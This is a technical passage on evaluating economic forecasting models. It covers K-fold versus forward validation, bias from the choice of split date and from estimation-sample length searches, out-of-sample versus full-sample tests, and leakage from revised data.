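An expanding sample automatically adds the validation data to the training set. By December 1999, Chi and colleagues' model trains on 478 examples, exactly half of which have targets in the validation period. With a rolling sample of 120 months, refitting replaces old data with new data.

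A penalty chosen on a small sample may not suit a larger one. Step 2 adds the penalty to the sum of the losses, so its weight per example falls as the sample grows. With 766 examples, it is 31 percent of what it was with 239. A lower weight is generally appropriate because a model fitted to more data needs less regularization. If the code averages the losses instead, a frozen λ keeps the same weight per example, and the model may be over-regularized.

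Refitting is harder for networks whose training stops when the validation error stops improving, because once the validation months become training data, their error no longer indicates when to stop. The simplest solution is to record how many passes through the data worked best and use that number for the refit. Chi and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of passes in advance, at 500 for the first fit and 100 for each later one.

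### Using the same test period again

The last column of the gains table shows the gains Chi and colleagues would have reported by picking the complexity level with the lowest test loss for each quantile. Their average gain would have been 11.5 percent instead of 8.7 percent. Nothing suggests that they did this, and they had only eleven models per quantile to choose from.

Teams often select a model on its test score indirectly. They may correct a real fault after each disappointing test but stop looking for faults when the score looks good, so the number of test runs is worth reporting along with the score.

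The same thing can happen across a whole field, even if every team uses the test only once. Chi and colleagues use a dataset that James Stock and Mark Watson first assembled, which now continues as FRED-MD. The stated aims of *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) include sparing researchers the work of collecting the data and making results easier to compare. The FRED-MD dataset began with 134 monthly series, 130 of which formed a complete panel from 1960. It changes as agencies discontinue or replace series. The April 2026 file has 126 series running from January 1959 to March 2026, according to the documentation for macroforecast.

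The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes a new version of FRED-MD every month and keeps the old ones, so a paper should name the version it used. For example, the bank's *Changes to FRED-MD* records that versions before August 2015 mistakenly contained unadjusted figures for new unemployment claims.

The EconPapers catalogue records 507 citations of the 2016 journal article *FRED-MD*. *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021), which introduces a quarterly companion dataset, lists random forests, LASSO regressions and large VARs among the methods researchers had already tried on the monthly data. Suppose 100 teams each test one new method that is no better than the benchmark, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding it better. On average, about five will report an improvement, and journals are more likely to publish those five than the other 95.

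Knowledge of past results also affects how researchers prepare the data. FRED-MD comes with a recommended transformation for each series, such as taking the change in its logarithm. For prices, the recommended transformation is the change in inflation. McCracken and Ng report that other researchers forecast inflation more accurately by using its level instead. Anyone who now adopts that transformation and tests on the same years is relying on a choice based partly on results from those years, even if their own code doesn't use the test period until the end.

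The design of the model can also carry information from the test period. Chi and colleagues chose a penalty that shrinks all the weights, instead of one that discards most predictors, partly because earlier research on large economic datasets favoured shrinkage. If that research used data from after 2000, it used data from their test period.

Only new data can fully solve the problem, and the period from February 2024 to March 2026 added just 26 months. The 17 percent test gain at the 95 percent quantile has a standard error of about 8 percentage points over 289 months. Over 26 months, the standard error would be about 27 points if the losses varied as much as before. A gain of the same size would reach twice its standard error only after about 21 years of new data.

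## K-fold or forward validation for choosing settings

Chi and colleagues chose their model's settings based on forecasts for dates after the training data. K-fold cross-validation doesn't keep to that order. It divides the data into K folds and forecasts each one with a model fitted on all the others, so a model fitted partly on data from 1978 may "forecast" 1965. Yet after comparing several ways of choosing settings for US macroeconomic forecasts, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concluded that K-fold "is the best practice".

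### How the experiment chose its settings

They forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates, at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. The forecasts cover the 456 months from January 1980 to December 2017. They use an expanding estimation sample that starts in 1960 and choose the settings again every two years.

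For the first choice, the sample is the 240 months from January 1960 to December 1979. In forward validation, the validation dates always follow the training dates:

1. Set aside the last 25 percent of the sample, which is the 60 months from 1975 to 1979.
2. For each candidate setting, fit the model on the earlier data and forecast the months set aside. Refit it every 12 months on an expanding sample, which makes five fits.
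3. Average the squared errors and keep the setting with the lowest average.

Their K-fold procedure uses all 240 months for validation:

1. Assign the months at random to five folds of about 48 each.
2. For each candidate setting, fit the model on four folds and forecast the fifth, until every fold has had its turn.
3. Average the squared errors and keep the setting with the lowest average.

In both cases, they then refitted the model on the whole sample with the chosen setting and forecast the following months. They also tried the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), two formulas that need no validation data. Both score a model by its fit to the training data, with a penalty for each parameter that is usually heavier in BIC.

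### What difference the method made

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues isolated the effect of the tuning method by comparing forecasts of the same variable, for the same month and horizon, from linear models that differed only in how they chose their settings. "Data-poor" models use only past values of the series they forecast, while "data-rich" models also use a panel of 134 monthly series. The table gives the change in *R²* relative to BIC, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

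| Method | All monthly models | Data-rich | Data-poor | All quarterly models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-fold | −0.04 (0.80) | −0.31 (0.71) | +0.24 (0.41) | −4.25 (1.94) |
| Forward validation | −1.35 (0.80) | −1.44 (0.71) | −1.26 (0.41) | −2.85 (1.89) |
| AIC | −0.51 (0.80) | −0.65 (0.71) | −0.37 (0.41) | −2.18 (1.82) |

In the monthly data, K-fold did about as well as BIC and 1.3 points better than forward validation. That difference is small compared with the gain from nonlinear methods, which raised *R²* by up to 23 points. In the pooled results, neither K-fold nor forward validation differed significantly from BIC. Forward validation was significantly worse than BIC only when the data-rich and data-poor models were analyzed separately.

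The last column comes from a check with quarterly US series, including GDP and consumption. K-fold scored 1.4 points below forward validation there, and BIC beat both, although Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe the quarterly results as consistent with the monthly ones. With Canadian monthly data, cross-validation made little difference. The evidence that K-fold is the best method is therefore much weaker than the conclusion suggests.

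Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also compared K-fold and forward validation across all the models that need one of them, including random forests and penalised regressions. K-fold was at least as good on average for almost every variable and horizon. Forward validation did worse mainly in forecasts of industrial production, unemployment and the interest-rate gap during recessions.

Their explanation is that small models forecast better in expansions and large ones in recessions, while forward validation tests the settings only on recent years. In a sample that runs from 1960 to December 2007, just as a recession was starting, the last 25 percent covers 1996 to 2007. By the NBER's dates, only 8 of those 144 months (6 percent) were in recession, compared with 13 percent of the whole sample.

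K-fold's advantage may therefore come from validating on more of the past rather than from training on later data. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because its forward procedure differs from K-fold in both respects.

### Choosing settings is not the same as measuring accuracy

The K-fold procedure in this experiment did not leak test data. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose the settings for January 1980, every fold came from 1979 or earlier. Some models forecast 1965 after training on data from 1978, but those errors only helped to choose a setting. The reported accuracy came from forecasts of months later than any in the folds.

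Using the five folds to choose settings is different from reporting their average error as the model's accuracy. That average comes partly from models trained on data from after the period they were scored on, and it is also the lowest among many candidates. Albelali and Ahmed's ten-fold temperature test used folds in place of a final test, so its inflated score is little evidence of whether K-fold chooses good settings.

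A forecaster can nest one split inside another to choose settings and measure performance on separate data. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes an outer loop that splits the data by time to measure performance, and an inner loop that splits each outer training portion again to choose hyperparameters. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends time-ordered folds inside the training period and a test period that the forecaster uses only once.

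K-fold can lead to poor choices of settings even inside the training period. If later data help some settings more than others, the setting with the lowest validation error may not be the best for real forecasts.

### Why K-fold can work for an autoregression

An autoregression forecasts a series from its own recent values. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that standard K-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors.

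Suppose that each window's inputs *x*ₜ are the last few values of the series and its target is

*y*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ) + εₜ,

where *g* is the true relationship and εₜ is the part that nobody could have predicted. The forecaster holds this window out and fits a model *ĝ* on the others. The squared error on the held-out window is

εₜ² + 2εₜ[*g*(*x*ₜ) − *ĝ*(*x*ₜ)] + [*g*(*x*ₜ) − *ĝ*(*x*ₜ)]².

The εₜ² term is the same for every candidate setting. The final term, which the forecaster wants to minimize, measures how far the fitted model is from the true relationship. K-fold will therefore rank the candidates correctly, on average, if the middle term averages zero.

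With independent data, the training set carries no information about the error εₜ in a held-out target *y*ₜ. In a time series, the inputs *x*ₜ all come before εₜ and cannot predict it. If the errors are uncorrelated, the targets of other windows cannot be used to predict εₜ either, even when they come later. Although *y*ₜ appears among the inputs of later windows, the model learns from those windows how *y*ₜ relates to the values after it, not how *y*ₜ itself was generated.

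An autoregression uses only earlier values, so it cannot average the two neighbours. That is why it can pass a test that the lookup table in the opening example failed.

The middle term is not exactly zero, however. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, notes that the fitted model still depends on εₜ because *y*ₜ is an input in some of its training windows. In Lusompa's one-lag example, the bias is certain to be zero only for the last observation, where all the training data are earlier. The bias can differ between candidates and so change which one is selected.

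The bias fades as the sample grows. Lusompa proves that it exists but does not measure its size, so it may be too small to matter in practice. Forecasters worried about it can use folds of consecutive observations, which Lusompa suggests may do better in small samples.

### Omitted lags and overlapping targets

The argument for K-fold fails if the errors are correlated, and leaving out a lag is one way to make them so. Suppose that a series follows

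*y*ₜ = 1.3*y*ₜ₋₁ − 0.4*y*ₜ₋₂ + εₜ,

but the model uses only the first lag. Its errors in neighbouring months then have a correlation of 0.37. A training window from the month after the held-out target now carries information about the held-out error, and a flexible model can use it.

Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, document an R function that runs K-fold cross-validation and then uses a Ljung–Box test to check for correlation in the errors across many lags. If the test is significant, they advise against using the cross-validated errors, because these may be too low.

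Adding lags does not remove the correlation in errors that overlapping targets cause. In the earlier example of total growth over four quarters, errors from neighbouring origins have a correlation of 0.75 even if the model is correct.

The overlap can lead a forecaster to choose the wrong setting. Suppose a slow-moving predictor contains no information about future growth. One candidate ignores it and always forecasts the average. The other finds the past quarter when the predictor was closest to its present value, and uses the growth that followed as its forecast. Because the predictor moves slowly, the closest match is often an adjacent quarter.

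If σ² is the variance of four-quarter growth and the adjacent quarter is in the training data, the expected squared errors are:

| Candidate | In shuffled K-fold | In a real forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecast the average | σ² | σ² |
| Copy the closest match | 0.5σ² | 2σ² |

In K-fold, the copied value has an expected squared error of 2σ²(1 − 0.75) = 0.5σ². In a real forecast, the latest usable target shares no quarters with the one being forecast, so the error is 2σ². K-fold would favor the useless predictor, even though copying in practice gives twice the error of forecasting the mean, which is σ².

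Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' targets overlap in the same way. For four of their five variables, the target is the average change over the horizon, so at a 24-month horizon neighbouring targets share 23 of their 24 months. With five random folds, the chance that at least one neighbour of a held-out month is in the training data is about 96 percent (1 − 0.2²).

The argument from uncorrelated errors therefore cannot explain their result at longer horizons. K-fold still did well at most of them, so the harm from the overlap must have been small on average or outweighed by the benefit of validating on more months. One of the few exceptions was data-rich models at the two-year horizon, where the overlap is greatest.

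### Folds made of consecutive dates

Keeping neighbouring dates in the same fold removes most of the overlap. This is called blocked cross-validation, and a forecaster can also leave a gap on each side of the block. Here is one fold under each scheme, for a series of 20 quarters:

| Scheme | Train on | Leave out | Validate on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random K-fold | The other 16 quarters | None | 3, 8, 14 and 19 |
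| Blocked | 1–8 and 13–20 | None | 9–12 |
| h-block, gap of 2 | 1–7 and 13–20 | 8, 9, 11 and 12 | 10 |
| hv-block, gap of 2 | 1–7 and 15–20 | 8, 9, 13 and 14 | 10–12 |
| h-blocked K-fold, gap of 2 | 1–6 and 15–20 | 7, 8, 13 and 14 | 9–12 |
| Forward, expanding | 1–8 | 13–20 | 9–12 |

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, traces how these methods developed. The original h-block method validates on one observation at a time and removes *h* observations on either side. Here *h* is the length of the gap, not the forecast horizon. The hv-block method validates on a block of 2*v* + 1 observations, which moves forward one step at a time. With 20 quarters and *v* = 1, it needs 18 fits per setting. The h-blocked K-fold version needs only K fits because its blocks do not overlap. Some writers also call this version hv-blocked,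 so the name alone may not show which method a paper used.

Schnaubelt recommends a gap long enough to make the observations on either side independent. A persistent series needs a long gap, which removes many training observations. The series in the embargo example would need a gap of about 22 quarters. In a training period of 182 quarters with five folds, gaps of that length on both sides of a middle fold would remove 44 of the 146 quarters otherwise available for training.

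If overlapping targets are the only problem, a much shorter gap is enough. In the quarterly example with a four-quarter target, that means removing three windows on each side of the fold. Some training windows would still have validation outcomes among their inputs, which does little harm if the model includes the right lags.

### When the economy changes

A gap between the training and test data does not help when the process changes over time. K-fold usually trains the model on data from both before and after the test period, but a real forecast is for dates after the training data ends.

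Suppose that average growth falls steadily from 4 to 2 percent over the sample and keeps falling at the same rate. The model's forecast is the average of its training data. Ignoring random variation from quarter to quarter, these are the mean squared errors with five folds:

| Where the error comes from | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Random K-fold | 0.33 |
| Blocked K-fold | 0.51 |
| Forward validation on the last four folds | 0.55 |
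| Forward validation on the last fold only | 1.01 |
| Real forecasts for a period as long as one fold | 1.45 |

Every scheme underestimates the error, random K-fold most of all. Forward validation over many dates is only slightly better than blocked folds here because its early tests follow short training samples, whose averages are less out of date.

Schnaubelt tested this on a larger scale, using 1,000 simulated series of 10,000 observations for each type of change. Each series was an autoregression with up to five lags. The first 80 percent of each series was available for validation, and the last 20 percent gave the true error. The table shows the typical gap between each scheme's estimate and the true value for a linear regression, in percentage points of *R²*. The gap is the root mean squared difference, calculated from Schnaubelt's figures.

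| Type of series | Random K-fold | Blocked K-fold | Forward, expanding | Last 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Average jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients fade by 10 percent | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jump | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients move in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

For stationary series, whose average, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time, K-fold was slightly more accurate than forward validation, because it uses more of the data. When the coefficients faded or jumped, forward validation was better. When they moved in cycles, K-fold was slightly better again, because old conditions returned.

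Random folds were never much better than blocked ones, and they were far worse when the average jumped. This is good evidence for using blocks whenever a forecaster uses K-fold.

The best method also depends on sample size. When the coefficients faded by 10 percent, cross-validation, especially the blocked kind, ranked best in samples of fewer than 2,000 observations. Schnaubelt attributes this to the noise from fitting on less data, which outweighs the bias from a changing process in samples that small. Every macroeconomic sample discussed so far is below that threshold. But the result applies to slow, mild change, and the inflation surge of 2021 was fast and large.

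Schnaubelt also used daily returns on S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, with models that predicted whether each stock would beat the median. For a random forest, the error rate estimated by random K-fold was typically off by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for blocked K-fold and 0.53 for a forward scheme. Accuracy in such tasks is typically only about 54 percent, and guessing would give 50, so a difference of half a point is substantial.

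Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, reached a similar conclusion with 62 real series, mostly half-hourly, hourly or daily records such as water use, air quality, river flows and share prices. They used eleven methods to estimate a model's error from the first 70 percent of each series, then measured the true error on the remaining 30 percent.

They then divided the series with a statistical test for stationarity. For the 31 stationary series, random K-fold had the best average rank of the eleven methods. For the 31 non-stationary series, it was among the worst, and the best methods were those that train a model on one stretch and test it on the next. Overall, they recommend repeating this from several randomly chosen dates. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while methods that preserve time order tended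 to overestimate it.

Cerqueira and colleagues also varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 observations and found no noticeable effect. This does not contradict Schnaubelt's threshold of 2,000, because these series were all stationary.

Neither study included GDP, inflation or unemployment. Both measured how well each scheme estimates a model's error, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured how well the models forecast after tuning. If a scheme understates every candidate's error by the same amount, the best candidate will still have the lowest estimated error. Schnaubelt notes that low variance in the error estimates usually matters more than low bias for choosing between models.

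K-fold looks less bad by that standard. When the coefficients faded, random K-fold's mean squared error was 2.0 times that of the expanding forward scheme, but its variance was only 1.4 times as large. K-fold can therefore estimate a model's accuracy poorly and still choose reasonable settings, which helps reconcile these studies with the macroeconomic experiment.

### What recent macroeconomic studies use

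Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2020. The 2025 and 2026 macroeconomic studies described in earlier sections do not use K-fold to choose settings. Chi and colleagues and Stevanović use forward validation, Carriero and colleagues calculate the settings from each estimation sample, and Anand and colleagues fix them in advance.

Four studies are too few to establish what most economists do, but the case for forward validation is fairly clear. It gives each model the same kind of task it will face in use. Unlike K-fold validation, it also does not depend on uncorrelated errors. This matters most at long horizons and for models with many predictors, since Bergmeir and colleagues' result supporting K-fold covers only pure autoregressions.

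The main practical argument for K-fold is that it is easy to use and needs less computation than forward validation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that most machine-learning packages include it. Chi and colleagues' 760 candidates would need 181,640 fits per quantile under forward validation with monthly refitting, but only 3,800 with five folds. Refitting less often would also reduce the number of fits. For linear models, BIC needs only one fit per candidate, and it did as well as K-fold in the monthly experiment and better in the quarterly one.

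Stevanović's five forward folds also avoid the narrow validation period that probably hurt forward validation in the 2020 experiment. In the quarterly example, validating on the last 25 percent of the training period would include only the 2001 recession, one of seven in that period. With five forward folds of 30 quarters each, the first model would train on 1960 to 1967, and the folds would cover six of the seven recessions and the high inflation of the 1970s. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did not test a forward scheme this broad, so their experiment doesn't show whether K-fold would still have done better.

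## US inflation forecasts and the choice of split date

Anyone who tests a model on later data must choose when the test period starts. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) studied how much that choice can change the conclusion about a model. They also measured how often a researcher who tries many dates will find an improvement that isn't real.

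Economists had no agreed rule for choosing the split date. Some used the first 20 years of data for estimation and tested on the rest, while others set aside the last 10 or 20 years for testing. One study of stock returns from 1947 to 2005 reported results for tests starting in 1965, 1976 and 2000. In a textbook, Stock and Watson advise readers to "pick a date near the end of the sample".

### One comparison, over 360 possible dates

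Hansen and Timmermann compared two regressions that forecast monthly growth in US consumer prices one month ahead. The smaller model uses inflation in the latest two months. The larger model adds four factors drawn from 131 economic series. The data run from 1960 to 2007, and they used the first ten years to calculate the first set of factors. After that, they recalculated the factors and coefficients on an expanding sample, so no forecast used later data.

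They then repeated the test for start dates from mid-1973 to early 2004. For each date, they calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the larger model as the one observed if the four factors were useless.

The p-value is close to 1 when the test period starts in mid-1973. It falls sharply for starts between 1980 and 1982, to below 0.10. For later starts it moves up and down, with a low of about 0.02. Two researchers with the same models and data could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one started the test period in 1975 and the other a few years after 1979.

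### What the statistic measures

The test statistic is

*T* = Σ (*e*²ₛₘₐₗₗ − *e*²ₗₐᵣ₉ₑ) / σ²,

where the sum covers every month of the test period, the *e*'s are the two models' forecast errors, and σ² is the estimated variance of the larger model's errors. A value of 3 means that the larger model's total squared error was lower by about three typical months' worth.

A later start date removes the earliest months from this sum, including most of those in which the larger model did worse than the smaller one. *T* was about −23 for the mid-1973 start and just above zero for the 2004 start. In 1973 the larger model's seven coefficients were estimated from less than four years of data, which made them very noisy. The link between inflation and the factors may also have shifted when the Federal Reserve changed its policy in 1979.

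Even useless predictors push *T* below zero on average, because estimating their coefficients adds noise to the forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann found a simple formula for how *T* varies in that case. If the errors have constant variance and the sample is large, it behaves like

√(1 − ρ) × (*X* − *Y*) + *q* ln ρ.

Here ρ is the share of the sample before the test starts, and *q* is the number of added predictors. *X* and *Y* are independent random variables, each the sum of the squares of *q* standard normal draws. The first term reflects chance and is as likely to help the larger model as to hurt it. The second is always negative and is the average loss of accuracy from estimating *q* useless coefficients.

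With two added predictors, the value needed for significance at the 5 percent level is 2[ln ρ − √(1 − ρ) ln 0.10]:

| Share of sample before the test | Average *T* if the predictors are useless | *T* needed at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.61 | −0.24 |
| 25% | −2.77 | 1.22 |
| 50% | −1.39 | 1.87 |
| 75% | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| 90% | −0.21 | 1.25 |

Earlier researchers had to estimate these thresholds by simulation. The usual table gave 1.80 for the half-and-half split instead of 1.87.

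In the first row, a slightly negative *T* is enough for significance. The larger model can forecast a little worse than the smaller one and still pass, because *T* tests whether the true coefficients on the added predictors are zero, not whether the model forecasts better with its estimated coefficients.

The same is true of the inflation comparison. If the estimation data start in 1970, as the range of dates implies, a *T* of about −0.6 gives a p-value of 0.10 under the formula for a test starting in January 1982. A low p-value would suggest that the factors contain information about inflation, but a forecaster who used them could still have done worse than one who didn't.

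Estimation noise does not fully explain the −23. With four useless factors and a start at 10 percent of the sample, the formula gives an average of only −9.2.

### How often a search finds something that isn't there

A 5 percent test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time if the researcher fixes the split date in advance. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 samples in which the added predictors were useless, and picked the most favourable date between 10 and 90 percent of each sample. These are the resulting false-positive rates:

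| Added predictors | 10 percent test | 5 percent test | 1 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 22.0% | 5.5% |

With one added predictor, searching for the best split date raises the false-positive rate about as much as reporting the best of three independent tests at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent). The increase is no larger because tests with neighbouring split dates share most of their data.

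Researchers can collectively search for a favorable start date if later researchers copy one that seemed to work for others. The same can happen when many researchers reuse one test period.

False positives are most common when the test starts late. With one added predictor, searching only split dates between 80 and 90 percent of the way through the sample gives a false positive more than 10 percent of the time. This is probably because late tests are short and change quickly as the date moves. Moving the split from 80 to 90 percent drops half the test period and gives the researcher close to a fresh draw, while moving it from 10 to 20 percent drops only a ninth. The results at all the early dates also depend heavily on how useful the predictor looks over the whole sample.

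The power of a test, or its probability of detecting a real effect, also falls as ρ rises, because a later start leaves fewer months to test on. When a predictor has a strong and steady effect, the lowest p-value usually comes from an early start date. An improvement that appears only in the last tenth of the sample therefore deserves more suspicion than one that appears in a long test.

### Adjusting the smallest p-value

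Hansen and Timmermann propose a test that remains valid after a search:

1. Calculate *T* for every start date in a range, such as 10 to 90 percent of the sample.
2. Convert each *T* into a p-value with the formula for that date. This puts the dates on a common scale, which matters because the same *T* can be significant at one date and not at another.
3. Take the smallest p-value.
4. Compare it with the smallest p-values from simulated samples in which the predictors are useless.

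With one added predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 percent for significance at the 5 percent level, and below 2.9 percent at the 10 percent level. With two added predictors, the thresholds are 1.1 and 2.4 percent.

The inflation result fails this test at the 5 percent level. Its smallest p-value appears as 0.023 in one sentence of the paper and 0.018 in another. The 10 percent threshold for four predictors is 0.020, so the result passes at that level only if 0.018 is correct. The sentence with 0.018 rules out significance only at the 5 percent level, which suggests that 0.018 is the updated figure.

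The printed 5 percent threshold for four predictors is 0.001, which is almost certainly a misprint. In the simulations, the smallest p-value fell below 0.01 in 5.3 percent of samples, so the threshold should be about 0.009. Both 0.018 and 0.023 are well above that.

Hansen and Timmermann also repeated the comparison on data from 1983 onwards, to avoid the change in monetary policy. The smallest p-value was 0.035, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after adjustment.

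US stock returns from 1926 to 2010 showed a similar pattern. The gap between yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds seemed to predict returns if the test started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it started earlier or later. The yield gap's smallest p-value was 0.034, which also fails the adjusted test. The dividend yield passed that test easily, with a smallest p-value below 0.001.

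### Searching over the length of the estimation sample

A researcher who uses a rolling estimation sample must similarly choose its length. A longer sample delays the first forecast and so shortens the test period. Inoue and Rossi developed tests that cover a range of lengths, usually from 15 to 85 percent of the data. One version uses the largest test statistic across these lengths and the other uses the average, each with its own critical values. For two models where neither is a special case of the other, the largest statistic has to exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96.

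They simulated series of 200 observations to measure false positives in nominal 5 percent tests:

| What the test compares | One fixed length | Best of five lengths | Best of all lengths from 30 to 170 | Adjusted test, largest statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model and a larger version of it | 5.2–7.1% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Two models, neither containing the other | 4.1–5.1% | 12.9% | 17.5% | 2.9% |
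| Forecast errors and zero bias | 2.6–5.3% | 13.6% | 25.3% | 3.7% |

Trying only five lengths did much of the damage.

Inoue and Rossi were equally concerned about the opposite mistake, in which an arbitrary length hides a predictor that helped for a time. In one simulation, the predictor worked for the first 80 observations and then stopped. A test using rolling samples of 20 observations detected it 93 percent of the time, but one using samples of 80 did so only 23 percent of the time, since its first forecast came just as the effect disappeared. The adjusted test detected it 94 percent of the time without anyone having to know the right length. In a similar simulation with two models, neither of which contained the other, the adjusted test detected the difference only 8 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a fixed length of 20.

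In their exchange-rate application, correcting for a search over estimation sample lengths strengthened the evidence. They tested two economic models against a "no change" forecast, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008 for ten countries. With the estimation sample fixed at 120 months, 4 of the 17 country-and-model pairs beat "no change" at the 5 percent level. With the adjusted test based on the largest statistic across lengths, 13 did. Most of the gains came from short samples, which suggests that the relationships changed over time. With the test based on the average statistic, only four pairs beat "no change", so the improvements were usually confined to certain lengths. Neither test corrects for having tested 17 pairs.

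The two approaches overlap when the estimation sample expands, because its initial length then determines the split date. Inoue and Rossi cover more kinds of estimation and model comparison. Hansen and Timmermann argue that their use of p-values treats the dates more evenly, since raw test statistics can have different distributions at different dates.

### Does holding data out waste it?

Some econometricians object to using a held-out period to test whether a predictor's true coefficient is zero, because a standard full-sample test uses all the data. Inoue and Kilian argued in the mid-2000s that out-of-sample tests have low power for this purpose. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) similarly wrote that he and Mariano had intended their 1995 test for comparing forecasts, and that for comparing models "simpler yet more compelling full-sample model comparison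 procedures exist".

Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, gave this objection a precise form in 2015. A Wald statistic measures how far a set of estimated coefficients is from zero, relative to their uncertainty. They proved that in large samples, when one model contains the other and the errors have constant variance,

*T* ≈ *W*(full sample) − *W*(data before the split) + *q* ln ρ.

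The out-of-sample test measures the evidence in the full sample minus the evidence from before the split. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the test statistic and this difference ranged from 0.93 to 0.98.

Suppose that a researcher adds two predictors, splits the sample in half and gets a full-sample Wald statistic of 8. The full-sample test gives a p-value of 0.018. The out-of-sample result depends on how much of that evidence came early:

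| Wald statistic before the split | *T* | Out-of-sample p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 0.007 |

The predictors in the first row fail at the 5 percent level because they already looked useful in the first half.

Starting the test period later can greatly reduce statistical power. If the predictor's effect is steady, the strength of the signal is proportional to the sample size times √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the sample before the test period. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the test period at 75 percent of the sample instead of 25 percent reduces power as much as discarding 42 percent of the data.

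Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied to Diebold in *Comment*. They accepted that out-of-sample tests have low power but defended them as protection against a search over models. They simulated 50 observations and a pool of useless predictors, then tried every model with four of those predictors. The true model was the benchmark, which used no predictors. In the sample used for fitting, a single four-predictor model had a 5 percent chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin. On new data, the chance that at least one model would do so reached 5 percent only when the pool had 20 predictors, which gives 4,845 models.

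The difference arises because extra coefficients always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them, but useless ones make forecasts of new data worse on average. The experiment somewhat favors out-of-sample testing because the new data were a second set of 50 observations, whereas a forecaster with one short series has to take the test data out of that series.

Hansen and Timmermann add that the protection is weaker with a test that adjusts for the estimation noise of larger models. The protection also does not cover a search over split dates. They recommend reporting both full-sample and out-of-sample results, and they consider a good out-of-sample score more likely to be spurious when the same model fits poorly in the full sample.

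Part of the disagreement is about whether to evaluate a model with its true, unknown coefficients or with the coefficients a forecaster can estimate, a distinction made in a survey by Clark and McCracken. Diebold's objection is strongest for the first kind of evaluation. In the second, a predictor with a small real effect can make forecasts worse if there are too few data to estimate that effect well, and an out-of-sample test measures this loss of accuracy directly. The test can also show when a method worked and when it stopped working.

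*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adapts the Diebold–Mariano out-of-sample test so that researchers can compare models without first testing whether they overlap.

### The conflict with a 70/15/15 split

In a 70/15/15 split, the test period starts after 85 percent of the sample. Start dates in this range are the most likely to produce a false positive in a search over split dates, and they leave a test with little power. By the formula for signal strength, starting at 85 percent instead of 50 reduces power as much as discarding 45 percent of the data (1 − √(0.15/0.50)).

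The usual alternatives have the same problem. The test period starts 80 percent of the way through the sample in a 60/20/20 split and 90 percent of the way through in an 80/10/10 split. Someone who tries all three splits and reports the best result is searching the range of split dates where false positives are most common. Choosing one split in advance or reporting every result, as Anand and colleagues did with their three splits, removes that bias but does not increase the test's statistical power.

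There are good reasons to start the test period late, since a model with many parameters needs a long training period and choosing its settings requires a separate stretch of data. If the forecaster fits the model only once, every quarter added to the test period is lost from training or validation.

An expanding estimation sample makes this trade-off less severe, because each test observation becomes training data for later forecasts. This let Chi and colleagues start their unemployment test after about 62 percent of their examples.

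The exact figures in this debate apply to small linear models. Hansen and Timmermann assume least-squares regressions on an expanding sample, squared-error loss, a smaller model contained in the larger one, and no hyperparameters to tune. Their false-positive rates of 15 to 22 percent are not estimates for a neural network, which usually has no simple full-sample Wald test, so holding data out is harder to avoid. But searching over dates can mislead a forecaster with any kind of model. A plot of the error difference for every reasonable start date needs no special theory and shows readers whether the result depends on one convenient choice.

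## Revised data and two-sided filters

Revised data can leak later information into the training period even if a forecaster fixes the split date in advance and purges every boundary, because statisticians may have calculated a figure many years after the date it describes. Today's figure for GDP growth in 1975 reflects source data and definitions that nobody had in 1975, and placing it in the training period doesn't remove that later information.

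### A leading index improved with hindsight

The US composite index of leading indicators combines about ten monthly series, such as building permits, share prices and new orders, that tend to turn before the economy does. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested whether the index could have helped forecasters at the time. They used the provisional and partly revised figures available each month, and refitted their models as the forecast origin moved forward.

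According to the summary in Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, the index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production for 1968 to 1988 when the forecasts used revised data. The improvement disappeared when they used the data available at the time, and a model using only past production often did best.

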